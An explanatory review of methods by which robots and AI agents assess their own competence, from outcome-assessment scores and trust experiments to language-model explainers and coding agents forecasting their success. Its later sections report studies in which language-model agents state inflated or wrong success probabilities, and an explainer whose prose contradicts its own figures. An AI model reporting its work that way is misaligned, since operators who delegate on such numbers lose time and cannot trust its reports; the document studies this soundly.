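Outcome assessment starts with a measure of the result, $z$, for which higher is better, and the lowest value the operator would accept, $z^*$. The program then works as follows:

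1. It simulates the policy many times and records $z$ for each run, which gives an estimated distribution $f(z)$.
2. It averages the margins by which runs beat the standard, and separately the amounts by which runs fall short of it. Runs on the other side of the standard count as 0 in each average.
3. It converts the ratio of the two averages to a score between −1 and 1.
4. It looks up the word for that score.

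The averages in step 2 are the upper and lower partial moments, which Israelsen and colleagues borrow from the analysis of financial portfolios:

$$\text{UPM} = \int_{z^*}^{\infty} (z-z^*)\,f(z)\,dz, \qquad \text{LPM} = \int_{-\infty}^{z^*} (z^*-z)\,f(z)\,dz$$

The score is then

$$I_O = \frac{2}{1+e^{-k\log(\text{UPM}/\text{LPM})}} - 1 = \frac{\text{UPM}^k-\text{LPM}^k}{\text{UPM}^k+\text{LPM}^k},$$

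where $k$ sets how steeply the score changes around 0. With $k=1$, a score of 0 means that the average margin equals the average shortfall.

Suppose three delivery robots each complete 100 simulated runs, and $z$ is how many minutes before the deadline the parcel arrives, so the standard is 0. The words come from a scale described below.

| | Results of 100 runs | Chance of arriving on time | UPM | LPM | Score |
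|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 80 arrive 5 minutes early, 20 arrive 5 minutes late | 80% | 4 | 1 | 0.60 ("good") |
| Robot B | 80 arrive 5 minutes early, 20 arrive 20 minutes late | 80% | 4 | 4 | 0 ("fair") |
| Robot C | 50 arrive 25 minutes early, 50 arrive 5 minutes late | 50% | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0.67 ("good") |

Robots A and B have the same goal probability, but B's late deliveries are much later, so B scores lower. Robot C has the same proportions as a synthetic case that Israelsen and colleagues use to illustrate the formula. It misses the deadline half the time but scores higher than A because its early deliveries are so early. An operator who only needs the parcel on time should choose A, but would choose C if they went by the score.

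The score does not always reflect the size of the margins. It is 0 if a robot misses the standard by a minute as often as it beats it by a minute, and it is also 0 if both margins are an hour. A robot that never misses in simulation scores 1, whether it arrives an hour early or a second early. Israelsen and colleagues separate self-confidence from the probability of success partly because a high probability may come from barely succeeding most of the time, but their formula reflects thin margins only if some runs also fail.

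### A standard in points

Planners usually maximise a total of rewards, so the simplest choice for $z$ is that total. Israelsen and colleagues use the example of a doughnut delivery truck that a motorcycle gang is trying to intercept. In one version, the truck gains 1,000 points for reaching its destination, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for every step on the road. A standard of 0 points is then equivalent to the goal event "arrives within ten steps without being caught". Few operators would guess this from the number alone, and changing the penalty per step would also change the event.

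The score also does not show why a result is poor. On one road network with several escape routes, a well-computed policy performed well. When the program stopped computing the policy too early, every simulated run on the same network ended below 0 points and the score was −1. That score was correct for the policy, but an operator might well conclude that the roads were the problem and cancel a delivery that needed only more computing time.

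Solver quality is meant to catch this. It compares the simulated rewards with those from a solver the designer trusts, or with a learned prediction of them if running the trusted solver would take too long. On a network of 13 junctions, searching six or more steps ahead was about as good as the trusted solver's nine. On one of 45 junctions, searching seven or ten steps ahead was far worse than searching 25. (Searching a single step ahead scored 0.83 there. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that solvers with a little more foresight hesitated to avoid the gang and lost points for loitering.)

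### Ranked outcomes and the goal probability

Many results don't fit on one scale of minutes or points. Generalised outcome assessment lets the designer sort them into ranked classes instead, numbered from worst to best, with $z^*$ as the lowest acceptable class. It replaces the two averages with

$$\text{UPM} = \sum_{z \ge z^*} (z-z^*+1)\,P(z), \qquad \text{LPM} = \sum_{z < z^*} (z^*-z)\,P(z).$$

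The extra 1 makes a result that only just meets the standard count in the robot's favour.

With two classes, failure and success, the UPM is the goal probability $p$ and the LPM is $1-p$, so the score is $2p-1$. A goal probability of 0.94 becomes a score of 0.88, which an operator can convert back. The score therefore gives the operator no information beyond the probability, and it requires learning a second scale.

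With three classes, two robots that are equally likely to deliver can have different scores. On its first attempt at the short route, the parcel robot delivers with probability 0.80, returns to the depot with probability 0.15 and gets stuck with probability 0.05. If the classes are stuck (1), back at the depot (2) and delivered (3), and only delivery is acceptable, the LPM is 2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.15 = 0.25 and the score is 0.52. A robot that also delivers 80% of the time but gets stuck on every failure scores 0.33. This difference matters to an operator who would have to fetch a stuck robot.

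The formula treats each class as one unit worse than the next, but the operator may not. For example, the designer might add a class between "stuck" and "back at the depot" for a robot that stops but restarts on command. Even if that outcome never occurs, "stuck" is now three classes below the standard instead of two, and the first robot's score drops from 0.52 to 0.45.

### Who drives?

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested outcome assessment on 155 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*. Each person had to get a simulated robot across a 31-by-8 grid. They could let it drive itself, drive it with arrow buttons, switch between the two at any time, or abort the mission. The map showed only the area around the robot and places it had already explored. Hitting a crater ended the mission in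 either driving mode. Debris knocked the robot into a neighbouring cell only when it was driving itself.

The robot gained 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 100 for a crater and 1 for each move. Before each mission with a report, its program simulated 100 runs, scored the rewards against a standard of 0 points, and displayed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal" above the map.

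The table gives the five possible words and the explanations that participants read beforehand. The last column is an illustration of what each word could mean as a goal probability, for a mission that takes 30 moves if it succeeds and ends in a crater after 15 if it doesn't:

| Score | Word | Explanation: the robot believes it will ... | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.75 | very bad | greatly fall short of expectations | Under 19% |
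| −0.75 to −0.25 | bad | fall short of expectations | 19% to 50% |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | fair | have an equal chance of exceeding or falling short | 50% to 73% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | good | exceed expectations | 73% to 92% |
| Above 0.75 | very good | greatly exceed expectations | Over 92% |

The explanation of "fair" is wrong for a score of this kind. A score near 0 means that gains and losses balance, and in the illustration a robot with a 70% chance of reaching the goal would still be "fair". (The formula as printed in the 2022 paper can't produce scores on both sides of 0, so the software must have used something closer to the one above.)

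Conlon and colleagues assigned each participant either a robot that reported its computed score or a robot that reported a randomly chosen word. They also had some robots follow the computed driving policy and others make a random choice about half the time. Every participant also completed missions without a report, and the totals work out to about eight missions per person.

Significantly fewer missions ended in failure with computed reports than without a report. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and report a Cramér's V of 0.22 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), but their test statistic and sample size give about 0.15, which is small. People also aborted more missions when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures were aborted missions rather than deliveries, though aborting may be the right decision on a hopeless map. The test also treated several missions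 by the same person as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

The analysis compares computed reports with no report and leaves out the random ones, so part of the benefit could have come from warnings making people more careful, whatever the warnings were based on. But the experiment may also have understated the benefit of good reports. As the paper describes the procedure, the simulations always used the computed policy, so when a robot drove half at random, its "informed" report described a policy it wasn't following.

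### Counting moves to measure trust

People's trust ratings depended mostly on how well the robot drove. The better driver scored 1.0 standard deviations higher for reliability and 1.13 higher for capability. Computed reports raised both ratings slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant.

Conlon and colleagues also measured trust by what people did. Their control proportion compares the number of moves the robot made by itself with the number the participant made:

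$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{participant}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{participant}}}$$

If the robot makes 24 of 30 moves and the participant makes the other 6, the control proportion is (24 − 6)/30 = 0.6. It is 1 if the participant never takes over and −1 if they make every move. Handing over control exposes the participant to the robot's mistakes, which is close to what trust means. The measure also doesn't rely on what participants say about themselves.

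Participants drove more when the report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good". This also held for computed reports alone. But Conlon and colleagues noticed that people tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate, so a robot that reports random words can get as much control as one that computes its chances. People weren't checking the reports against the robot's driving, though they had only a few missions in which to do so and perhaps would have learned in time.

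A high control proportion doesn't always indicate trust. A robot that wanders makes more autonomous moves, which raises the proportion. A robot that drives into a crater after five autonomous moves scores 1, the maximum. The measure also doesn't distinguish an operator who takes over for the six moves near the debris, which is skilled supervision, from one who takes over for six moves on open ground.

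Conlon and colleagues observed that people still used automatic control on some missions where the robot reported poor confidence, and suggest that future work look for a bias towards automation. The bonus scheme may also explain this. Each mission started with 5 points, and a participant lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each manual move. Aborting at the start kept 2 points, so letting the robot drive the whole way was better on average if its chance of success was above 40%. In the illustration, "bad" covers chances on both sides of 40%, so a participant who read it had to guess which side applied, while a report of "45%" would have given them a number they could use.

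Another 2022 paper, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed), reports that self-assessments improved performance and the choice of autonomy level in a navigation task, and also increased trust. The two 2022 papers may draw on the same experiment, because a page on Conlon's website, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, describes a single grid-world study with 155 participants and much the same findings.

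A separate experiment with the doughnut truck adds support. According to Israelsen and colleagues' summary, 255 people decided whether to approve or cancel each delivery, with a heavy penalty if the gang caught the truck and a light one for cancelling. People who saw both the outcome assessment and the solver quality completed more deliveries on average than the other groups and trusted the truck slightly more. Participants could only approve or cancel a whole delivery, so the experiment doesn't show whether reports help people decide when to take over mid-delivery.

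### When to recalculate

A score calculated before the mission can go out of date. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) covers robots whose parts wear out or whose surroundings change while they work. A program could rerun its simulations after every move, but the computation required grows with the number and length of the runs. Event-triggered assessment reruns them only when the robot observes something unlikely under its model.

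The trigger is a surprise index. It is the total probability, under the model, of all observations that are no more likely than the actual one:

$$\text{SI}(o) = \sum_{o'\,:\,P(o') \le P(o)} P(o')$$

A low index therefore means a big surprise. Suppose the model predicts that crossing a corridor takes 10 seconds with probability 0.90, 20 seconds with probability 0.08 and 40 seconds with probability 0.02. A 20-second crossing has an index of 0.10 and a 40-second crossing 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, only the 40-second crossing makes the program recalculate.

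Some triggers will be false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, a mission with 30 such crossings has a 45% chance of at least one that takes 40 seconds. A needless recalculation does little harm, but an operator who is alerted each time may start to ignore the alerts. A lower threshold would avoid this but delay the detection of real changes.

Recalculating also helps only if the simulation receives new information, such as the robot's current position or a blocked corridor. If the floor has become slippery but the model still assumes it is dry, the program will detect the surprise and then compute another score for a dry floor. The surprise is still worth reporting, because it is evidence against the model, and the outcome score is calculated on the assumption that the model is correct.

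Tests with people now include physical robots. According to Israelsen and colleagues, a 2024 study by Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir used real hardware, so participants could see its successes and failures, and had findings similar to those of the earlier experiments. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, another page on Conlon's website, describes a study in which 21 people worked with a live ground robot that updated its prediction during the mission. The study tests whether the updates help people divide their attention between the robot and other tasks. This is the practical reason for a trigger, which lets the operator look away until something changes. The page describes the design but gives no results.

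### Forecasts from learned models

The methods described so far require a model that a program can simulate. The Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported work on systems that have to learn one. In 2022 and 2023, Aastha Acharya, Rebecca Russell and Nisar Ahmed trained deep generative models, neural networks that learn to produce plausible data, to forecast how a robot's mission would unfold. Draper, the company where Russell worked, names the DARPA programme as a funder of this work.

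Such a model takes the robot's state and action and generates a possible next state. Repeating this to the end of the mission gives one simulated run, and many runs give a distribution of outcomes to compare with the standard. Small errors can build up because each step starts from the previous step's output. The 2023 work therefore forecasts two kinds of uncertainty over long missions. One comes from chance events in the world, such as a gust of wind. The other comes from situations that were rare in the network's training data, and more data can reduce only this kind.

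DARPA asked its teams for ways to measure four properties of a self-assessment:

| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Does it include everything that affects the system's competency? |
| Correctness | Does it get the effect of each influence right? |
| Fidelity | Does it predict the level of competency accurately? |
| Reliability | Does the system then perform at the level it stated? |

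To test fidelity, Acharya and colleagues compared their forecasts with outcomes using the Brier score. Israelsen and colleagues report that the learned models gave well-calibrated long-term forecasts of success and failure. They point out that a good Brier score doesn't mean the robot performs its task well, since a robot that constantly fails and predicts each failure would also score very well.

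The most recent application is to an uncrewed aircraft. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon (2025) found that generalised outcome assessment captured changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve mission-critical outcomes. The paper also analyses how much computing the reports need.

### Is a score harder to check than a probability?

The Brier score applies only to probabilities, which is a problem for the whole approach of reporting self-confidence scores. If a robot reports an 80% chance of reaching its goal, an operator can check whether it succeeds about 80% of the time, but a self-confidence score of 0.6 doesn't predict how often anything will happen. Acharya and colleagues could test their forecasts because they used a version of outcome assessment that counts only successes and failures, which makes the score a goal probability on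 another scale.

An operator could still test a full score by recording how early or late each delivery was and computing the same averages from real missions. This takes more data than counting successes, because a few very late deliveries can dominate the lower average. It also works only while the standard and the classes stay the same. Once the score is converted to a word, the operator can check even less, because "good" covers everything from 0.25 to 0.75.

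Israelsen and colleagues would answer that operators want to know how late the parcel might be, or how likely the robot is to return undamaged, and that a probability of delivery leaves out both. They also argue that a useful self-assessment has to cover the quality of the model and the solver behind the probability. Both points are fair, and robots A and B show why the first matters.

But neither requires combining everything into one number. "80% chance of arriving on time, and about 20 minutes late otherwise" describes robot B more fully than "fair" does, and an operator can check both parts. Israelsen and colleagues suggest computing the score for a range of standards to get a "confidence profile". In the version that counts only successes and failures, the profile is a list of goal probabilities, such as the chances of delivery within 10, 15 and 30 minutes. An operator with a deadline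 could read off the one they need.

A single word may still be better than a goal probability for an operator who is watching several robots and has seconds to decide. The experiments don't show whether this is true, because they compared the words only with random words or with no report.

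## Language models that describe a policy, tested against exact probabilities

In every template so far, the planner fills in the blanks, so the number is always one it computed, though the sentence around it may mislead. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can answer questions that no designer foresaw. But it produces numbers the same way it produces words, so a percentage in its answer may be the planner's figure or a guess.

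### From a filled blank to free text

*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) presents templates for dispatchers who assign passengers to vehicles. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and explores the promising ones most. When a dispatcher asks whether a passenger will be late, the program can answer that the vehicle missed the desired drop-off time in about 10% of about 150 simulated futures, and that the expected delay averages around 23 minutes.

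This template has its own flaws. The search also tries later decisions that the planner would not make, so the 10% may include bad choices as well as bad luck. The 23 minutes seems to be the average over late arrivals only, and the average over all futures would be closer to two minutes. But the flaws are the same in every answer, so a designer can find and fix them once.

*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets people ask questions in their own words. A language model matches each question to one of 26 types and writes a logical expression. A program checks the expression against the search records, and a language model uses the result to write the answer. On 620 questions, giving the language model this result raised an automatic score for factual consistency from 26% to 68% with Llama 3.1 and from 42% to 72%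 with GPT-4o.

In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) removed the logic and gave the language model the search statistics directly. Their sample answer explains why an agent crossing slippery ice moved left. The answer's prose puts the risk of moving down at 34.1%, but the list underneath puts it at 78.4%. Moving left has a risk of 58.4%. If 34.1% were right, moving down would be much safer than moving left, and the answer's reason for rejecting it (high risk) would be false. Lu and colleagues discuss the answer's length and the actions it leaves out, but not this contradiction. Their check for risk information, which 19 of 21 answers passed, tested only whether an answer mentioned it.

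Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested explanations from a language model that was given only a decision tree summarising an agent's behaviour. With these explanations, 29 participants had about four times the odds of correctly predicting the agent's next move as with no explanation. But their judgements of which explanations contained false information had no significant relation to which ones did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect invented facts. That conclusion is too firm for so small a study, since the figures imply a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 10 for the odds ratio for detecting false information. Even so, the result gives little reason to rely on operators to catch a wrong percentage.

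### Seven small worlds with known answers

In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) asked language models questions with precomputed answers. They used seven small MDPs: crossing slippery ice, taking a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, measuring water with jugs, delivering an item, trading stocks, scheduling jobs, and controlling the water level behind a dam. For every reachable state $s$, the model checker Storm computed $V(s)$, the maximum probability of reaching the goal; $Q(s,a)$, the same maximum if the first action is $a$; and, where needed, $D(s)$, the minimum probability of ending up in an unsafe state.

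They derived ten types of question from these results. A bottleneck is a state that every successful run passes through, and a dead end is a state with $V(s) = 0$.

| Question | Correct answer | Cases that count as hard |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the goal from this state? | $V(s)$ | The probability is near 0.5 |
| Is this state a bottleneck? | Yes, if blocking it puts the goal out of reach | The state lies on many paths |
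| Which action is best? | Any action with the highest $Q$ | Few of the actions are best |
| Which action is worst? | Any action with the lowest $Q$ | Few of the actions are worst |
| How do all the actions rank? | The order of their $Q$ values | Two actions are nearly equal |
| Does this set of states contain a bottleneck? | Yes or no | Some state in it lies on many paths |
| Does this set contain a dead end? | Yes or no | Its lowest probability is near 0 |
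| Which of two states is more promising? | The one with the higher $V$ | The two are nearly equal |
| Which of two states is safer? | The one with the lower $D$ | The two are nearly equal |
| Which of two states is the bottleneck? | The one that blocks the goal | The other lies on many paths |

Gross and Spieker rated the difficulty of each possible case and used up to 20 of the hardest for each question. For the probability question, the difficulty is $1 - 2\,|V(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, which is 1 for a probability of 0.5 and 0 for a probability of 0 or 1. Selecting hard cases had a modest effect. In 220 comparisons with randomly chosen cases, the hard cases gave a lower score 75 times, a higher score 61 times and the same score 84 times.

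The test included three models that anyone can download or run through a hosting service. Qwen3.5 reasons step by step before it answers, Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion adjustable parameters, and Gemma 3 1B has one billion. Each model answered every question once, in a fixed format that a program could grade. The test also included a set of randomly chosen answers.

### How likely is the goal?

Over all questions, Qwen3.5 scored 0.85 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70. Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43, which is below the random program's 0.51. These are the scores for the probability question alone, on the cases selected as hard (the averages in the last row are calculated from the published scores):

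| World | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 1B | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, goat and cabbage | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Water jugs | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Delivery | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Slippery ice | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Stock trading | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Job scheduling | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Dam | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

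According to the paper, an answer to this question passes only if it equals $V(s)$. That rule would be harsh because no finite decimal equals 16/17, the parcel robot's probability on the short route, so "0.94" would fail along with "0.10".

The published scores don't fit this rule. With at most 20 cases, the highest possible score below 1 is 0.95, but Gemma 3 1B scored 0.99 on the delivery task. A program that guessed at random scored about a half, though it would almost never hit the exact value.

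The scores look more like average closeness, $1 - |\text{stated} - \text{exact}|$. On that measure, a random guess between 0 and 1 scores 0.75 on average when the exact probability is 0.5, and 0.50 when it is 0 or 1. The random program's scores are close to one of these two values in every world. If this reading is right, Qwen3.5 missed the exact probability by 19 percentage points on average, Gemma 4 31B by 26 and Gemma 3 1B by 32.

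An average error of 19 points would be too large for choosing between routes with 90% and 94% chances of reaching the goal. The results look worse when each world is considered separately. Qwen3.5 was perfect on the two classic puzzles, but nothing in them happens by chance, so the probability is always 0 or 1 and the model only has to judge whether the puzzle can still be solved. Judging by the random program's scores, the exact probabilities in job scheduling and at the dam were probably near 0.5. None of the language models did better than random guessing in those two worlds, where a program that always answered "50%" would have scored close to 1.

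A high score doesn't necessarily mean the model calculated anything, either. Where the exact probabilities hardly vary, a model can score well by repeating one number, which may be how the smallest model outscored the largest on stock trading. Choosing cases near 0.5 makes this worse, because an answer of "50%" is then nearly right every time. Cases with probabilities spread from 0 to 1 would be a better test. It would also help to report the average error alongside a measure of whether the model gave higher probabilities to better states.

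### What the averages and the questions leave out

The smallest model's below-chance result is weaker than it looks. In four of the seven worlds, every contestant, including the random program, scored exactly 0 or 1 when judging which state was more promising and which was safer. A random program would almost never score that way over 20 cases, so each of these scores probably comes from a single case, yet it counts as much in the average as a score from 20. Without these scores, Gemma 3 1B averages 0.50 and the random program 0.47, so the small model is no longer below chance. The two larger models are still well ahead, at 0.83 and 0.72.

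All the questions concern the best possible policy, so a correct answer can still overstate the chances of a robot that follows a worse one. Gross and Spieker say that questions about a fixed policy fit the same scheme. Storm can compute those answers too, and Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) use it in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* to check policies in which a language model chooses the actions. But the scores above don't show how well language models would answer questions about a fixed policy, since a model may answer as if the policy were sensible when it isn't.

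Zhang and colleagues found something similar in a simulated rescue. Without a summary of the agent's behaviour, GPT-4 tended to assume the agent was clearing rubble to reach victims. When the agent was exploring first and its current move fitted either aim, GPT-4 explained none of those moves correctly.

Gross and Spieker argue that a model which fails their questions cannot faithfully explain any policy in that world. This holds for a language model that has to work out the facts itself, but a model that receives "0.90" from a planner only has to repeat it correctly. Lu and colleagues' example and the 2025 paper *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* both suggest that models can fail at this too. In the 2025 paper, two language models recovered few of the correct explanations although their prompts contained all the necessary information.

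The test is meant to indicate how far to trust the same language models where no formal model exists. Failures on the test probably predict performance in those settings better than successes do. If a language model can't estimate the chance of finishing a small set of jobs on time, there is little reason to believe its estimates for a real factory. Success on a river-crossing puzzle is weaker evidence, because the puzzle is famous and the language model may have memorized the solution. Real settings also lack the tidy descriptions supplied in the prompts, and Gross and Spieker warn that rewording a description can change the scores.

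Some of the failures may be due to the prompts, though. The paper's sample prompt, which asks a different question, gives the positions of the exit and a trap on a grid but not the probability of slipping. If the prompts for the probability question also left this out, nobody could have computed the exact answer from them. Gross and Spieker also caution that their results may not extend to larger tasks or to proprietary models, and the three models they tested don't include the strongest ones of 2026.

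### Leaving the facts to the planner

A designer can have a planner compute the facts and use language models only to converse about them, as Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) did in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*. Their planner treats every action as certain to work, so the system can tell a user that two goals conflict but can't give the probability that a plan will succeed.

In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the system works as follows:

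1. A language model matches the question to one of six types, here "How can this goal be achieved?", and identifies the goal as cooking dinner.
2. A planning program computes which goals the parent would have to give up, here the match.
3. A language model turns this result into a sentence, such as "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

The program in the middle step finds minimal unsolvable subsets, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, though dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable. It also finds minimal correction sets, which are sets of goals that must all be removed to make the remaining goals achievable together.

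Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system with 131 people, who had 15 minutes to choose among 19 family activities with 224 conflicts. Each activity was worth points, and the best possible combination was worth 27. The 66 people who used the language models scored 20.8 on average. The other 65, who chose from fixed questions and read template answers, scored 20.5, and the difference was not significant. People who used the language models rated the explanations significantly more helpful. They also asked half as many questions (11.4 against 22.8), partly because one free-form question, such as whether any other goal would fit, could trigger several computations.

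In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33). More capable or more motivated people may have asked more questions, so this doesn't show that the conversation helped them.

In a manual check of 100 questions, the language model correctly identified both the type and the goals in 91. Most errors led to an unnecessary request for clarification or to skipping a computation the question required. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the final sentences were faithful to the computed conflicts, and Lu and colleagues' answer went wrong at this step.

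The same division of work would suit goal probabilities. A language model would turn "Will it get there before lunch?" into a query with a goal and a deadline, and a model checker would compute the answer for the policy in use. Fouilhé and colleagues' interface also displays its interpretation of a question before answering, so an operator could notice a missing deadline. Identifying the question may be harder for a planner that works under uncertainty. Lu and colleagues' system identified the right action in only 15 of 21 questions.

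Before showing an answer, a program could compare each number in it with the model checker's output. This check would have caught the 34.1%, but it would not catch a correct 94% attached to the wrong event, such as delivery on this trip instead of delivery eventually. To prevent that, the designer could use a template for the sentence containing the probability and let the language model handle the rest of the conversation.

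## Language-model agents that predict their own success

A language model can also be the planner. In a coding agent, for example, the model reads a task and a record of everything done so far, writes the next command, reads the result, and repeats this until it submits a solution. The network itself is the policy. Nobody has a transition model for the agent's world, because the states would include every possible condition of the software, and nobody knows the probability that a given edit leads from one state to another. A model checker therefore has no model from which to compute the probability of success.

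An engineer could still estimate the probability of reaching the goal by running the agent on the same task many times, each time in a fresh copy of the software, and counting the successes. But this requires a program that can recognise a success, and once a run succeeds, the operator has a working solution and no longer needs a forecast.

An operator can instead ask the model for its probability of success, which takes little computation. No equation, certificate or witness supports an answer such as "72%", so an operator can check such answers only by comparing many of them with the actual outcomes.

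### A hundred software tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, made this comparison for three leading models of the time. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems with tests that decide whether a solution works. The tasks are substantial, with changes averaging 107 lines across four files. For each task, one agent wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code), and another agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success in four ways:

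- Before the work, it read the task and the code but could not run or change anything.
- During the work, it read the record after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it reviewed the finished patch.
- In a bug hunt, it reviewed the finished patch with instructions to look for faults before giving a number.

The first estimate is about any attempt the model might make at the task, while the two reviews are about one particular patch, so they do not all estimate the same probability.

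| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average stated chance: before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average stated chance: after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average stated chance: bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC: before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC: after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC: bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Brier score: bug hunt | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

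Every average estimate in the table is far above the success rate. After reviewing its patches, Gemini estimated an average 77% chance that they worked, but only 22% did. Its advance estimates were even less accurate.

For all three models, estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished work did, although the reviewer had more information. The differences are too small to be conclusive. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% intervals overlap, at 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the advance estimate was 45% and warned that the agent might not find the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer saw tidy code and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

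Estimates made during the work fell as it went on, but they fell for successes and failures alike. Claude's average dropped from 58% to 17%, which is below its real success rate, and it dropped slightly further on the tasks it went on to solve. An operator who stopped a run because the number was falling would often have stopped a good one. (Gemini is a partial exception: its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.)

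The bug hunt gave the best calibration of the three main methods for every model. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it only lowered probability estimates overall, by an average of 0.11 for patches that worked and 0.12 for those that didn't. For the other two models, it lowered estimates more for failed patches than for working ones, as a useful review should, but there were so few tasks that this difference could be due to chance.

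Using each model's overall success rate as the prediction for every task would give Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, better than any that Kaddour and colleagues report for these methods. An operator with a record of past tasks could do this without asking the agent anything.

The bug hunt's explanations may be more useful than its probabilities, because a programmer can check an explanation but not a single probability. In one task, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of success because it looked like the code around it. The bug hunter gave it 25% and explained that a later function would drop the new field from the output, which a programmer can check in a few minutes.

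### Delegating at 70%

Suppose an operator accepts a patch without checking it whenever the reviewing agent gives it at least a 70% chance of working. This rule is sensible if a good patch saves her 30 minutes and a bad one wastes 70, because the expected gain and loss are then equal at 70%. If the stated probabilities were calibrated, at least 70% of the patches she accepted would work.

Across the three models, 28% of the patches worked, and 72% of the failed ones received an estimated chance of success of at least 70% in ordinary reviews. An operator who accepted every patch rated at least 70% would accept about 52 bad ones out of 100 patches reviewed. The paper doesn't give the share of good patches rated that high, but even if all 28 were, only 35% of the patches she accepted would work. In that case, she would save 14 hours on the good patches and lose about 61 on the bad ones. With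 the bug-hunting review, 45% of the failed patches still reach 70%, so she would accept about 32 bad patches and still lose time overall.

If she applied the rule to Gemini's advance estimates to decide which tasks to hand over, she would hand over nearly all of them, and about 78 in 100 would fail.

Could she correct for the overconfidence? She could subtract 55 points from Gemini's reviews, and the average would then be right. But with an AUROC of 0.51, the reviews hardly distinguish good patches from bad ones, so the best correction would give nearly every patch about 22% and she would accept none. The scouting robot's confidence statements helped people because they were lower when the robot was wrong. (Kaddour and colleagues had no human participants, so how far real operators would follow such numbers is a separate question.)

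Newer agents also overestimate their chances of success, to different degrees. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chances on two sets of command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone, then had each model attempt each task 32 times. On the harder set, GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 15 percentage points. Two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 24 and 41 points. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success and failed all 32 attempts.

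Adding these gaps to the success rates gives predictions of about 63% for Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 22% of attempts, and about 56% for Tmax-9B, which solved 32%. An operator who chose the model with the higher prediction would pick Qwen3.5-9B, the less successful of the two.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence with all three of its ways of asking, and attributed it to agents justifying actions they had already chosen. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents in the other two studies were overconfident before they had taken any action.

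### Training the number on outcomes

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trains an agent to estimate its probability of success instead of using its untrained estimates. The main experiment uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At every step, the agent writes an action and a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the whole episode will succeed. During training, it attempts each task six times, and the outcome of each attempt is the label for every step in that attempt.

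The reward for a stated probability $c$ is based on the Brier score, with $Y = 1$ for success and $Y = 0$ for failure:

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

This is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability gives a higher expected score than stating anything else. If the true probability is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-c)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-c^2] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2.$$

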